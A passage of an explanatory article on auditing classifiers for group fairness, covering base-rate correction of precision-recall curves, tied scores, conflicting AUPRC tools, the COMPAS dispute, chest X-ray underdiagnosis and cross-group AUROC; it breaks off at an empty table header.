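The formula corrects a single operating point, as in the RARE25 example, and an auditor needs to apply it with each group's own recall, FPR and real base rate. To correct a whole precision-recall curve, the auditor can weight the test cases. Each positive gets a weight of real base rate / test base rate, and each negative gets a weight of (1 − real base rate) / (1 − test base rate).

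Suppose a balanced test set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives from group B, where the real base rate is 2%. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for positives and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for negatives. The 800 flagged positives then count as 32 people and the 50 flagged negatives as 98, so precision is 32/130, or about 0.25, as in the population. These weights also give the right average precision for the real base rate. Weighting uses every positive in the data, while the resampling that Jaspers and colleagues used shows how much results would vary in a test set with few positives.

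Both methods assume that the test set's positives and negatives resemble those in the population, which is often untrue. Górski and colleagues ran their own classifier, Baszta, on several Polish datasets at one fixed set of thresholds. Its FPR was 0.055 on plainly safe text, 0.36 on the harmless prompts of the benchmark above and 0.855 on forum posts that were full of swearing but that moderators had left up. The right FPR for the formula depends on the text the classifier will be used on, which weighting cannot determine.

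*HateDay* shows the same problem. Averaged over models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on a suite of hand-written test sentences, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. The rarity of hate speech in random tweets explains part of the drop. Tonneau and colleagues also found that, on average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and that hatred over politics was more common in most of the random samples than in the academic datasets.

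The AUROC is no more reliable in such cases. In the competition that Jaspers and colleagues organised, one team's AUROC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images and fell to 0.771 on a separate development set.

It is usually best to collect two samples per group. A random sample of the real population gives the base rate and, because most of its members are negatives, the FPR. An enriched sample supplies enough positives to measure recall. The enriched positives should come from the same source as the ordinary ones. Positives taken from users' complaints, for example, will probably be more blatant than average and make recall look too high.

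The auditor should also check whether any test cases were in the training data. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 examples of one public benchmark in their own training set. Their classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe text was 0.997 on that benchmark and 0.562 on the benchmark above, which had no such overlap. They searched only for identical texts, so they could have missed near-copies.

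### Joining the points

A test set gives a finite number of operating points, so drawing the curve requires interpolating between them. On a ROC chart, straight lines between neighboring points are correct, because tossing a weighted coin for each case to choose between the two thresholds can reach any point on the line.

Choosing randomly between two thresholds, with varying odds, traces a curve on a precision-recall chart. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold, the classifier flags 5 positives and 5 negatives. At the next, it flags 10 positives and 30 negatives. Moving to the second threshold therefore adds 5 true positives and 25 false positives, or 5 false positives for each extra true positive.

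| True positives | False positives | Recall | Correct precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The correct curve sags below the line because the new flags are much worse than the old ones and quickly outnumber them.

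The error can be very large. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, there are 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the only known point has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. At that point the classifier has found about nine positives with no false positives, and nothing is known about how it ranks everyone else. Straight lines from this point to the two ends of the chart give an area of 0.50, while the correct method gives 0.031. Under the correct method, each positive after the ninth comes with about 132 false positives, so precision drops from 1 to 0.07 by the tenth.

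Average precision uses a step rule to avoid the problem. It multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at the lower of the two thresholds. Between the two points in the table, the step rule gives an area of 0.063, compared with 0.080 for the correct curve and 0.094 for the straight line (the trapezoid rule). The step rule therefore underestimates the area a little when points are far apart.

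When every case has its own score, the points are close together and the choice hardly matters in a large sample. The trapezoid can even give a lower value than average precision, as it does for the earlier ranking of five people (0.71 against 0.75). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2016), in *Precrec*, likewise found only small differences between linear and non-linear areas on randomly generated data. They warn that small datasets, heavy imbalance and tied scores can leave wide gaps between points.

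### Tied scores

Tied scores are common in audits because many classifiers put people into a few risk bands and some output only yes or no. Cases with the same score cross the threshold together, so they add only one point to each curve. In the table above, the 5 positives and 25 negatives between the two thresholds could all have the same score.

Average precision can then vary widely with the order of cases in the file if the software uses that order to break ties. The 5 tied positives add 0.15 to average precision if they come before the 25 tied negatives and 0.05 if they come after. The correct amount is about 0.08.

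Drawing straight lines across tied scores also distorts comparisons between groups. If an auditor has only the yes-or-no decisions at the threshold of 1.64 for groups A and B, each group has one real point, plus the end of the curve where everybody is flagged.

| Method | Area for group A | Area for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Step rule | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Correct interpolation | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

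Connecting the points with straight lines raises the area under group A's curve by about a sixth and more than doubles the area under group B's, which hides much of the gap between the groups.

### Differences between software tools

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools and estimated that researchers had used them in more than 3,000 published studies. Most of the tools gave identical AUROCs, but the tools computed AUPRC in different ways.

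| Tool | How it handles ties | Faults in the area |
|---|---|---|
| The straight-line options in scikit-learn and yardstick | Straight line | Overestimates across ties; always starts from a precision of 1 |
| MLeval | Straight line | Overestimates across ties; does not cover every level of recall |
| ROCR | Correct interpolation | Always starts from a precision of 1; leaves out some points |
| PerfMeas | Order of cases in the file | Depends on file order; does not cover every level of recall |
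| PRROC, precrec, TensorFlow | Correct interpolation | None of these |
| Weka, TorchEval; the average precision options in scikit-learn and yardstick | Step rule | None of these |

Starting from a precision of 1 is a fault when the highest-scoring cases include negatives, since the classifier never reaches that precision.

In one test, Chen and colleagues used data on 836,148 blood cells and a classifier that output only yes or no for whether a cell was of a certain type. The ten tools gave six different AUPRCs for the same predictions, from 0.416 to 0.684. Another test involved 13 teams that had competed to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team ranked first by some calculations and last by others.

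Chen and colleagues tested the versions available in August 2023. There appears to be no published repeat with newer versions, so the faults may or may not remain. A small test can show whether a particular tool has them. In the test data, 5 positives and 5 negatives score 0.9, 5 positives and 25 negatives score 0.5, and the other 10 positives and 1,970 negatives score 0.1. The area under the precision-recall curve should be 0.19 by the step rule or 0.22 by correct interpolation. A tool that wrongly joins the points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1, gives 0.35.

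Chen and colleagues advise authors to state the tool, its version and its method, and to report results from two tools with different methods where they can. For an audit, using the same tool and method for every group matters at least as much.

### Which labels an audit needs

An audit needs the score, group and true class of each person in the test set. The true class is usually the hardest to get. Labels for flagged cases are enough to measure precision, but recall also depends on the positives that the classifier missed. Wróbel and colleagues could not report recall for this reason. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) makes the same distinction and measures recall on a random sample of all posts.

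Finding missed positives takes many labels. In group B, the classifier leaves 9,350 people unflagged, and 40 of them are positives. If an auditor labels a random 1,000 of the unflagged, about four will be positive, and each will represent 9.35 positives in the full unflagged group. Estimated recall would be 0.85 if the sample contained three positives and 0.74 if it contained six. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps, as long as the auditor weights each case by how many people it represents.

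Labels also have to mean the same thing in every group. Tonneau and colleagues used a different team of three annotators for each language or country. They gave all the teams the same guidelines and trained each team until its members agreed well enough with one another, but that does not guarantee that the teams agreed with each other. A team that was stricter about what counts as positive would lower its group's base rate and change the measured precision for that group, even with the same classifier.

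### When records miss more positives in one group

Many audits take the true class from existing records, such as diagnoses, complaints or arrests, and count any positive missing from those records as a negative. Suppose that the records contain only 60% of a group's positives, and that whether a positive is recorded does not depend on the person's score.

| | A, complete | A, 60% recorded | B, complete | B, 60% recorded |
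|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Recall is unchanged because the recorded positives are a fair sample of all positives. Precision falls to 60% of its true value in both groups, since 40% of the correct flags now look like false alarms. The FPR more than doubles in group A but barely changes in group B, where the missing positives are few compared with the negatives. The missing positives therefore distort the ROC curve too, especially in a group with a high base rate. If records are complete for B but not for A, the audit will show an FPR more than twice as high in A, although the classifier treats the two groups identically.

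Records often contain nearly all the flagged positives but few of the others, because a flag may lead somebody to investigate. If group B's records contain all 160 flagged positives but only 10 of the 40 that the classifier missed, precision is right, but recall appears to be 160/170, or 0.94, instead of 0.80. The classifier therefore seems to work better for a group when fewer of its missed cases are found.

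An auditor can detect both problems by thoroughly checking a random sample of people whom the records count as negative, in each group and on both sides of the threshold. If the records miss the same share of positives at every score, dividing the measured precision by the share of positives that are recorded corrects it (0.48/0.60 = 0.80). If the share varies with the score, the auditor has to estimate the number of missing positives separately for each range of scores.

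## How groups with the same ROC curve can be treated differently

A fairness audit can be inconclusive even when the labels are complete and the base rates are correct. In the running example, groups A and B have the same ROC curve, with an AUROC of 0.96, so the classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in both. Members of the two groups can still fare very differently, and how differently depends on the threshold and the kind of score it applies to.

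### One threshold on the raw score

At a threshold of 1.64, precision is 0.80 in group A and 0.25 in group B, because their base rates are 20% and 2%. Precision is also lower in group B at a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Recall in both groups | FPR in both groups | Flags in A | Precision in A | Flags in B | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 1,130 correct, 80 false | 0.93 | 113 correct, 98 false | 0.54 |
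| 1.64 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1,600 correct, 400 false | 0.80 | 160 correct, 490 false | 0.25 |
| 1.28 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1,770 correct, 800 false | 0.69 | 177 correct, 980 false | 0.15 |

Each row is a single point on the ROC chart, because recall and FPR are the same in both groups. Precision differs between the groups in every row. A stricter threshold raises it in both, but the odds that a flag is correct are always 12.25 times as high in A as in B. This is the ratio of the groups' base-rate odds, which are 0.25 in A and 0.0204 in B. Average precision is 0.89 in A and 0.58 in B.

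Whether this counts as unequal treatment depends on whether one compares people with the same true label or people who are flagged. At the middle threshold, a negative has a 5% chance of being flagged in either group, and a positive has an 80% chance. But three out of four flags in B are false, compared with one in five in A. If a flag leads to a police search or a biopsy, most of the people searched or biopsied in B are negatives.

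### One cut-off on a calibrated probability

The raw score does not reflect how common positives are in a person's group. Many tools report probabilities instead. To calibrate these by group, a developer must multiply the odds of the group's base rate by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a given raw score is among positives as among negatives.

In the running example, the likelihood ratio at a raw score of x is e^(2.49x − 3.10), which is 2.7 at x = 1.64. A person in A with that score has odds of being positive of 0.25 × 2.7 = 0.67, or a probability of 0.40. A person in B with the same score has odds of 0.0204 × 2.7 = 0.055, or a probability of 0.05.

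This conversion keeps the ranking of people within each group the same, so neither ROC curve changes. Suppose the developer now flags everyone with a probability of 0.5 or more, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score at which the probability reaches 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.81 |
| Recall | 0.754 | 0.375 |
| FPR | 0.036 | 0.0025 |
| Correct flags | 1,510 | 75 |
| False flags | 290 | 24 |
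| Precision (from unrounded counts) | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The same cut-off now puts the two groups at different points on their shared ROC curve. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 4 in A but 49 in B, because B has a much lower base rate. The likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there, because lowering the threshold slightly raises recall and FPR in proportion to how common the newly included scores are among positives and negatives, respectively. A therefore operates where the slope is 4, and B where it is 49, very close to the left edge.

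The classifier is half as likely to flag a positive in B as a positive in A, and 14 times as likely to flag a negative in A as a negative in B. If a flag leads to treatment, sick people in B are worse off than those in A, because the classifier misses 125 of the 200. If it leads to detention, innocent people in A are worse off than those in B.

Equal cut-offs don't equalise precision either. With a calibrated score, precision is the average probability among the people flagged, and more of A's flagged people have scores far above 0.5. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) makes this point about calibrated scores in general.

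The developer could instead leave group membership out of the model. The model would then use the combined base rate of 11% and assign a probability of 0.5 to anyone with a raw score of 2.08. At a threshold of 0.5, recall would be 0.66 and the FPR 0.02 in both groups. But the probabilities would be wrong, because among people assigned a probability of 0.5, 67% would be positive in A and 14% in B.

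### Why equal recall, equal FPR and equal precision conflict

The precision formula explains why no choice of threshold gets rid of the problem. In its odds form, the odds of precision are the odds of the base rate times recall/FPR. If two groups have the same recall and the same FPR, the last factor is the same for both, so their odds of precision differ by exactly as much as the odds of their base rates. Equal precision requires the last factor to differ, which means that recall, the FPR or both must differ. Chouldechova solves the formula for the FPR:

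FPR = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × recall

Suppose an auditor demands a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.80 in both groups. The FPR must then be 0.05 in A and 0.004 in B. On B's ROC curve, recall is 0.44 at an FPR of 0.004, and precision reaches 0.80 only when recall drops to 0.33.

The usual summary of this result, that the three standards can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect, is slightly too strong. A classifier that never flags a negative has an FPR of 0 and a precision of 1 in every group, and it can also have a recall of 0.50 in every group, although it misses half the positives. This exception disappears if the auditor also requires unflagged people to be equally likely to be negative in each group, because missed positives make up a larger share of the unflagged where the base rate is higher.

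Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which doesn't involve a threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Negatives have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available information predicts every outcome with certainty.

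A short argument shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate b. If positives average x and negatives average y, then b·x + (1 − b)·y = b, which rearranges to:

y / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b)

Calibration requires y/(1 − x) to equal the odds of the base rate, where x is the average probability given to positives and y is the average given to negatives. Groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same x and the same y unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the running example, the calibrated probabilities of positives average 0.71 in A and 0.40 in B, and those of negatives average 0.07 in A and 0.01 in B.

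Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so allowing small violations of the conditions doesn't remove the conflict.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that scores calibrated by group can still produce decisions with equal recall and equal FPR. The conflict in these theorems arises only when both requirements apply to the same thing, either the scores or the decisions. In the running example, cut-offs of 0.40 in A and 0.05 in B on the calibrated probabilities reproduce the raw threshold of 1.64, so both groups have a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05. Precision still differs between the groups.

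Petersen and colleagues give another example of two groups with identical ROC curves. The groups are equally large, have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and receive scores that match each person's true risk. Petersen and colleagues consider the model itself fair because it is calibrated and separates positives from negatives equally well in each group. But they show that using it to select people can leave one group heavily over- or under-represented, depending on the cut-off. They therefore recommend judging the model and the decisions separately.

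Garg and colleagues extend the comparison to statistical parity, under which the classifier flags the same share of each group. A classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equal precision only if recall is inversely proportional to the base rate. In the running example, recall in A would have to be a tenth of recall in B. Even a perfect classifier violates statistical parity when base rates differ.

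### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known public argument about algorithmic fairness was largely about this conflict. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, made by a company then called Northpointe. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts defendants as positive if they were arrested again within two years and as flagged if they scored 5 or more.

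| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Recall | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.59 |

ProPublica emphasised the errors COMPAS made. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk. Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures and that COMPAS had about the same precision and AUROC for both groups.

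The figures support both sides. Chouldechova found that precision was about equal for Black and white defendants at cut-offs of 4 and above, and that the scores were approximately calibrated. ProPublica's own measure of ranking accuracy, a version of AUROC that accounts for time to arrest, was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. An earlier Northpointe study reported 69% and 67%, respectively.

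We can also use the table to check roughly whether the two groups share a ROC curve. If scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, as in the running example, their operating points would imply an AUROC of 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. So the two groups were at very different points on almost the same curve.

Chouldechova's formula shows how much of the gap in FPR was unavoidable. If Black defendants had had the same precision (0.59) and recall (0.52) as white defendants, their FPR would still have been 0.38, compared with 0.23 for white defendants, because of the difference in base rates. The actual gap was wider because the common cut-off also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to be arrested. Lowering the FPR for Black defendants to 0.23, with precision at 0.59, would have meant missing about 70% of those who went on to be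 arrested.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and preferred 7. Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at that cut-off too. She also found that the gap persisted among people with similar criminal records. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk rating were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

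Chouldechova illustrated the effect of such a gap with a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants is then the gap in FPR multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's figures and a 12-month range, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who don't. Among people who do reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months more. No court used exactly this rule, but it shows that equal precision doesn't imply equal punishment for people who behave alike.

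*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica's journalists assembled their dataset left too large a share of reoffenders in it. The two-year reoffending rate was 45.1% in their data and 36.2% after a correction. As the precision formula implies, this error barely affects the FPR or recall but overstates precision. If recall and the FPR stay the same, overall precision falls from 0.61 to about 0.52. ProPublica's headline finding therefore survives the correction. Northpointe's defence relies on precision figures that were probably too high, though correcting them doesn't necessarily change how the two groups compare.

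Equal AUROC within each group also does not determine how people in one group rank against people in the other. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) found these cross-group rankings to be very uneven on COMPAS data.

### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

A similar pattern appears in medical imaging, where the main harm is a missed illness. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They studied the label "no finding", which means the image shows no disease. A positive here is a healthy patient, so the FPR is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy.

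In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the FPR was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. For example, Hispanic women were more likely than white women to be wrongly called healthy. In one of the other collections, the most affected groups were men and patients over 80, but the result for patients over 80 came from only 37 "no finding" images.

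The opposite error, calling a healthy patient ill, was generally less common in the groups with more missed illness. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this pattern as selective underdiagnosis. They concluded that the models were not simply noisier for these groups, because noise would have increased both errors. We would also expect this pattern if the groups were at different points on similar ROC curves.

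A difference in base rates between age groups could produce this. Young patients are ill far less often, so "no finding" is true of them much more often. Like group A with the calibrated score, they have a higher recall for "no finding" and a higher FPR at a common cut-off. Their precision should also be higher, and the model was in fact right more often when it called a young patient healthy than when it called an older patient healthy. An auditor who looked only at precision would have concluded that the model favoured the young.

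Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did not settle whether the models separated ill from healthy patients equally well in each racial group. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, repeated the analysis on one of the collections, using a test set of 1,757 images from the five largest racial groups. They again found a significant gap between racial groups in specificity (one minus the FPR), but no significant gap in AUROC. The ROC curves of Black and white patients looked similar, but the same threshold put the two groups at different points on their curves.

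This replication gives stronger evidence that error rates differ between groups than that their ROC curves are equal. Sutariya and Petersen aimed to include 35 images of each label for each racial group, so the AUROC for "no finding" is based on only about 35 healthy patients per group. With so few, a real AUROC gap of 0.05 could easily go undetected. The specificity figures are more reliable because they are based on the ill patients, who were roughly nine times as numerous.

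Newer models have similar gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model trained on X-rays and their reports, without disease labels. In the largest dataset, Black patients, women and patients aged 18 to 40 were again more likely to be wrongly called healthy, and the groups with more missed illness again had fewer false diagnoses. FPR differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

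Yang and colleagues' results also suggest how a model could treat groups differently without being given group labels. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of each image, which identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. A model that can infer a patient's group can, in effect, use that group's base rate, as the calibrated score does in the running example. This is a plausible explanation of the gaps, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

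### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates may be poor evidence of whether a classifier is fair if they follow from unequal base rates. They argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. The right cut-off depends on the benefits and harms of the decision. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the decision-maker should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

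If the same risk cut-off applies to everyone, people with the same risk get the same treatment. Recall, FPR and precision will usually still differ between groups, because they also depend on how many people in each group are far above or far below the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everybody, but you can tell whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard only from decisions about people near the cut-off.

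Corbett-Davies and Goel tested the argument on the Broward County data with their own model for predicting arrests for violent offences. The base rate was 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. The model's AUROC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but with a common cut-off of 25% the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. That gap is hard to explain by worse information about Black defendants, since the model's AUROC was slightly higher for them.

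The best way to equalize the FPR would be to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the rest of its argument requires this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go home. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that Black communities could be worse off, because most victims of violent crime know the person who harmed them.

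In the running example, moving from the calibrated cut-off of 0.5 to the raw threshold of 1.64 equalises recall and the FPR between the groups, but raises their total errors from about 930 to 1,330. In B, the change finds 85 more positives and produces 466 more false positives. The raw threshold flags people in B whose probability of being positive is as low as 5%, but nobody in A whose probability is below 40%.

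Corbett-Davies and Goel also showed that an equal FPR can be a sign of worse predictions. They blurred the scores of Black defendants by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The FPR of Black defendants fell to that of white defendants only when their AUROC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. The FPR can also fall for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If police began arresting another 2,000 harmless people from group A, none of whom the classifier flagged, A's FPR would fall from 0.05 to 0.04 without making anyone in A better off.

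Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise the objection in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They asked how the best possible model would perform if groups differed in, for example, their base rates, their characteristics or how an illness presents. Optimal prediction was not enough to guarantee equal performance in any of the settings they studied.

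Equal recall and equal FPR followed in only one setting, where groups differ in their base rates but positives look alike in every group, as do negatives, and the model doesn't use group membership. In the running example, the raw score meets these conditions and gives equal error rates. The calibrated probability doesn't, because it uses group membership.

Pfohl and colleagues propose testing whether a difference in risk explains a performance gap between groups. An auditor reweights the whole population until its scores have the same distribution as one group's, then compares the population's performance with that group's. In the running example, with calibrated probabilities, the population reweighted to match B would have B's recall of 0.375 and FPR of 0.0025, so the difference in risk would explain the whole gap. If a gap remained after reweighting, the same score would correspond to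 different risks in different groups.

They tried this approach on US census data. When the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, those differences generally did not explain much of the variation, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

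### What can be said in reply

The objection shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove that a classifier is biased, but the objection doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased.

A classifier can be calibrated and apply one cut-off to everyone while leaving out useful information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this with the example of a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's neighbourhood. The estimates could be perfectly calibrated, yet the bank would deny loans to creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas.

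In the running example, a developer could give everybody in B a probability of 0.02. That score is calibrated, and no cut-off above 0.02 would flag anyone in B. The reweighting test would not detect a problem either, because people with the same score are equally likely to be positive in both groups. B's ROC curve would reveal the problem, since its AUROC would be 0.5. An auditor who wants to attribute a gap to differences in risk therefore has to check the ROC curves as well as calibration. If B's curve is much lower than A's, the developer may have collected worse data on B or fitted the model badly.

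Pfohl and colleagues likewise warn that their analysis concerns models that fit the data well. In the census data, one small group had poorly calibrated scores even when the model used race and ethnicity, and fitting a separate model for that group improved the scores. The researchers suggest that the data included too few people from the group for the shared model to fit it well.

Differences in risk may also come partly from the labels. Arrest records show only whom the police caught, not who committed a crime. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and that a difference between groups in the chance of being caught could make fairness tests misleading.

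Suppose two groups have a true base rate of 20%, but the police catch 60% of the offenders in one and 30% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 12% and 6%. A score calibrated on these records will be twice as high on average in the first group, and someone making the objection would excuse the resulting gap as a real difference in risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which they consider less prone to it than arrests for minor ones. The labels in the X-ray collections could have a similar flaw, because software extracted most of them from doctors' reports, and doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups.

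Yang and colleagues compared their model with three radiologists on the same 666 images. The model was about as accurate overall as the radiologists, but its gaps between groups in missed diagnoses were much larger. If differences in how common each disease is in each group made these gaps unavoidable, the radiologists might have been expected to show similar gaps. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some subgroups of the 666 images must be very small, and the radiologists may have been operating at different points on their own ROC curves.

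Finally, explaining a gap in error rates doesn't remove the harm. Among Broward County defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had received a higher-risk rating. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, and Pfohl and colleagues say fairness depends on the effects of the policy that uses the model.

Even Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off is only a starting point, because it assumes that a given kind of error does the same harm no matter whom it affects. They mention that detaining a Black defendant might do more social damage than detaining a white one. In the running example, a hospital that used the calibrated score would miss 125 of the 200 sick people in group B. It could find this unacceptable without concluding that the score was biased, and could lower the cut-off for everyone or pay for a more accurate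 second test.

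## Pooled curves and errors between groups

A score ranks people from all groups on one list. If a clinic treats the patients with the highest scores, patients from different groups compete for the same places. Auditors usually summarise this ranking with one ROC curve for the whole population or a separate AUROC for each group. Either summary can look good even when the score ranks members of one group poorly against members of the other.

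### What goes into a pooled AUROC

The pooled AUROC is the chance that a random positive from the whole population scores above a random negative from the whole population. The two people may come from the same group or from different ones. Kallus and Zhou prove that the pooled AUROC is a weighted average over every combination of groups g and h:

pooled AUROC = sum of (share of all positives who are in g) × (share of all negatives who are in h) × (AUROC of g's positives against h's negatives)

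When g and h are the same group, the last factor is the within-group AUROC. When they differ, it is a cross-group AUROC.

Suppose a developer replaces the score in the running example with a worse one. Within each group, the new score barely separates positives from negatives (AUROC 0.60), but it is much higher for people in A than for people in B.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Weight | AUROC | Contribution |
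|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 16.0 million | 0.409 | 0.60 | 0.245 |
| A | B | 19.6 million | 0.501 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| B | A | 1.6 million | 0.041 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| B | B | 2.0 million | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The contributions add up to a pooled AUROC of about 0.76, even though the score is little better than guessing within either group. Half of all pairs consist of a positive from A and a negative from B, and the score orders nearly all of them correctly because it ranks A above B. A score of 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B would have a pooled AUROC of 0.73.

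The pooled figure is correct, because group membership does predict the outcome here, with a base rate ten times as high in A. But 0.76 is a very misleading measure of how well the score tells individuals apart.

The pooled curve is misleading in the same way. Normal score distributions with equal variance reproduce the AUROCs in the table if positives score on average 0.36 standard deviations higher than negatives in the same group, and each class in A scores on average 1.97 standard deviations higher than the same class in B. At a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean of B's negatives, the pooled recall is 0.69 and the pooled FPR is 0.31. Within either group, an FPR of 0.31 would give a recall of only 0.45, so the pooled curve lies far above both groups' curves. The same threshold flags 63% of A's negatives and 5% of B's, and 75% of A's positives and 10% of B's.

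An offset between groups can also lower the pooled AUROC. Adding 2 points to the original score of everyone in B, as a badly adjusted measuring device at one hospital might do, leaves each group's AUROC at 0.96. But A's positives now outscore B's negatives only 64% of the time, and the pooled AUROC falls to 0.80. In that case an auditor would detect the problem from the pooled AUROC but not from the separate ones.

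### How a small group disappears

Group B is half the population in the running example but has only 200 of the 2,200 positives, so pairs within B have a weight of only 5%. The weight of a group's own pairs is its share of the positives times its share of the negatives, so it shrinks quickly as the group gets smaller.

If the original classifier scored B's positives like B's negatives, B's AUROC would fall from 0.96 to 0.50. The table shows how the pooled AUROC changes for two sizes of B.

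| People in B | Positives in B | Weight of pairs within B | Pooled AUROC before | Pooled AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.961 | 0.919 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.961 | 0.959 |

With 500 people in B, the classifier is useless for the whole group and the pooled AUROC is still 0.96 to two decimal places.

### Ranking one group's positives against another's negatives

Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group AUROC xAUC. xAUC(a, b) is the chance that a random positive from group a scores above a random negative from group b. The xAUC disparity is xAUC(a, b) minus xAUC(b, a). In the table of pairs above, xAUC(a, b) is 0.95 and xAUC(b, a) is 0.13, although the within-group AUROCs are equal.

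Kallus and Zhou computed xAUC for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. They trained their own logistic regression on 6,167 people's records because COMPAS's ten-point scores were too coarse for a detailed analysis. They labeled people who did not reoffend within two years as positive (Y = 1) and people who reoffended violently as negative. A high score therefore means low risk, the reverse of ProPublica's coding.

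The same analysis was run on three other datasets that fairness researchers often use. The last column compares each group's positives with the other group's negatives.

| Dataset and positive outcome | Group | Within-group AUROC | Cross-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
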